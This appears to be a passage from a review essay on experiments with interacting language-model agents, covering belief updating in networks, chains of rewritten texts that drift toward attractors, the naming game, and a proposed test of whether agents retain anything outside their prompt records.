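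Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, tested an equation for how beliefs spread through a network. Agents had to identify a film from three candidates, using clues such as "crime" or "romance". The answer was always *Pulp Fiction*. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private clue and then learned its neighbours' current beliefs. In the equation, an agent first updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then multiplies this belief by its neighbours' beliefs, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

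For instance, suppose there are only two films, and two agents with equal weights give *Pulp Fiction* probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The combined figures are √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 for *Pulp Fiction* and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 for the other film, which become 0.667 and 0.333 when rescaled to sum to 1. Economists call the method non-Bayesian because the agent does not work out what evidence its neighbours' beliefs are based on, and may count the same evidence twice.

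The beliefs of agents running on gpt-oss-120b stayed close to the equation's predictions in networks of 12 and 23 agents, and the gap did not grow over time. The agents converged on the right film. However, part of the fit comes from the experiment's design, because the software prompted each agent to follow the equation's two steps in every round, first updating on a clue and then revising in light of its neighbours. Firsova and colleagues did not compare the equation with an alternative, such as a simple average of beliefs.

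The test also provides little evidence about retention, because each prompt contained the agent's own previous belief. An agent's confidence in *Pulp Fiction* after ten rounds was a row of numbers that the software had saved and included in the next prompt. If the software had supplied another agent's numbers, the agent would presumably have continued from those.

Formal definitions can leave the place of storage open too. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, define an interactive learning system as one in which each agent's new internal state depends on what it observes and on information from other agents:

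new state = f(observation, information from others)

An agent's previous state does not appear in f, so it can matter only through the information the agents exchange. Agents that keep nothing between rounds therefore meet the definition as long as they respond to one another. Ferrarotti and colleagues attribute such agents' adaptability to in-context learning on top of what they acquired in training, which is consistent with this reading. The definition is useful for describing how a group develops, but a system can meet it even if no agent in it has learned in Dube and colleagues' sense.

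### Chains of rewritten texts

Agents that pass a text along a chain keep no record of their own, so any change in the text must come from how the model rewrites its input. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of language models and tracked their toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Biases too small to notice in one output accumulated, and texts often moved toward typical end states, which they call attractors. This effect was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues found that distortions also built up when models repeatedly translated a text, although careful prompting reduced them.

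One way to look for an attractor is to start many chains from different texts and fit a line:

final value = a + b × starting value

Texts largely keep their starting values if b is close to 1. If b is close to 0, the chain has erased those values and all texts end near a / (1 − b), which is 0.375 when a = 0.3 and b = 0.2.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of ideal learners converge to the learners' prior, so the attractor might be the language model's prior. Perez and colleagues' results are compatible with that idea, but the strength of the pull varied with the instructions, which means an attractor depends on the prompt as well as the model. A better test would be to give the model the same instructions with no input text and check whether what it writes resembles the texts at the ends of the chains.

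In the naming game, repeated interaction does not always lead a group to the option its members initially prefer. Single Llama agents favoured "straight", but groups of them settled on "gay". The outcome depends on how the model responds to every history that can arise during the game, so the model's first choice is not enough to predict it.

### Withholding or exchanging the history

These experiments would provide better evidence about learning if they ended with a private test. After a group had settled on M, the experimenter would stop the game, change the record in each agent's prompt, and have each agent choose once more without a partner or feedback. The table compares an agent that has only this record with one that can also write notes and has saved "M usually works".

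| Record in the prompt at the test | Agent with the record only | Agent that also saved a note |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | M | M |
| None | No preference | M |
| Taken from an agent in a group that settled on Q | Q | Depends on which text has more influence |

The agents of Ashery and colleagues are designed to retain nothing from past interactions outside their record, so the results of removing or replacing that record are almost certain in advance. Without its record, a Llama 3.1 agent would receive the same prompt as in its first interaction, and would again choose M about 51% of the time. If its record contained just two matches on Q, it would choose Q about 99% of the time, whatever it had played before.

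The result is uncertain only for agents with persistent memory, like those on Moltbook, or with weights that training can change. For them, an empty record is an imperfect control because it also removes every sign of a game in progress. A record with equal numbers of Qs and Ms would avoid that problem, but Llama 3.1's answers after two mismatches show that such a record may still make one letter more likely. The experimenter should therefore show the same record to fresh agents with the original weights, as in the forum example. If the experienced agents choose M more often than the fresh ones, they have kept something from the game that was not in the record.
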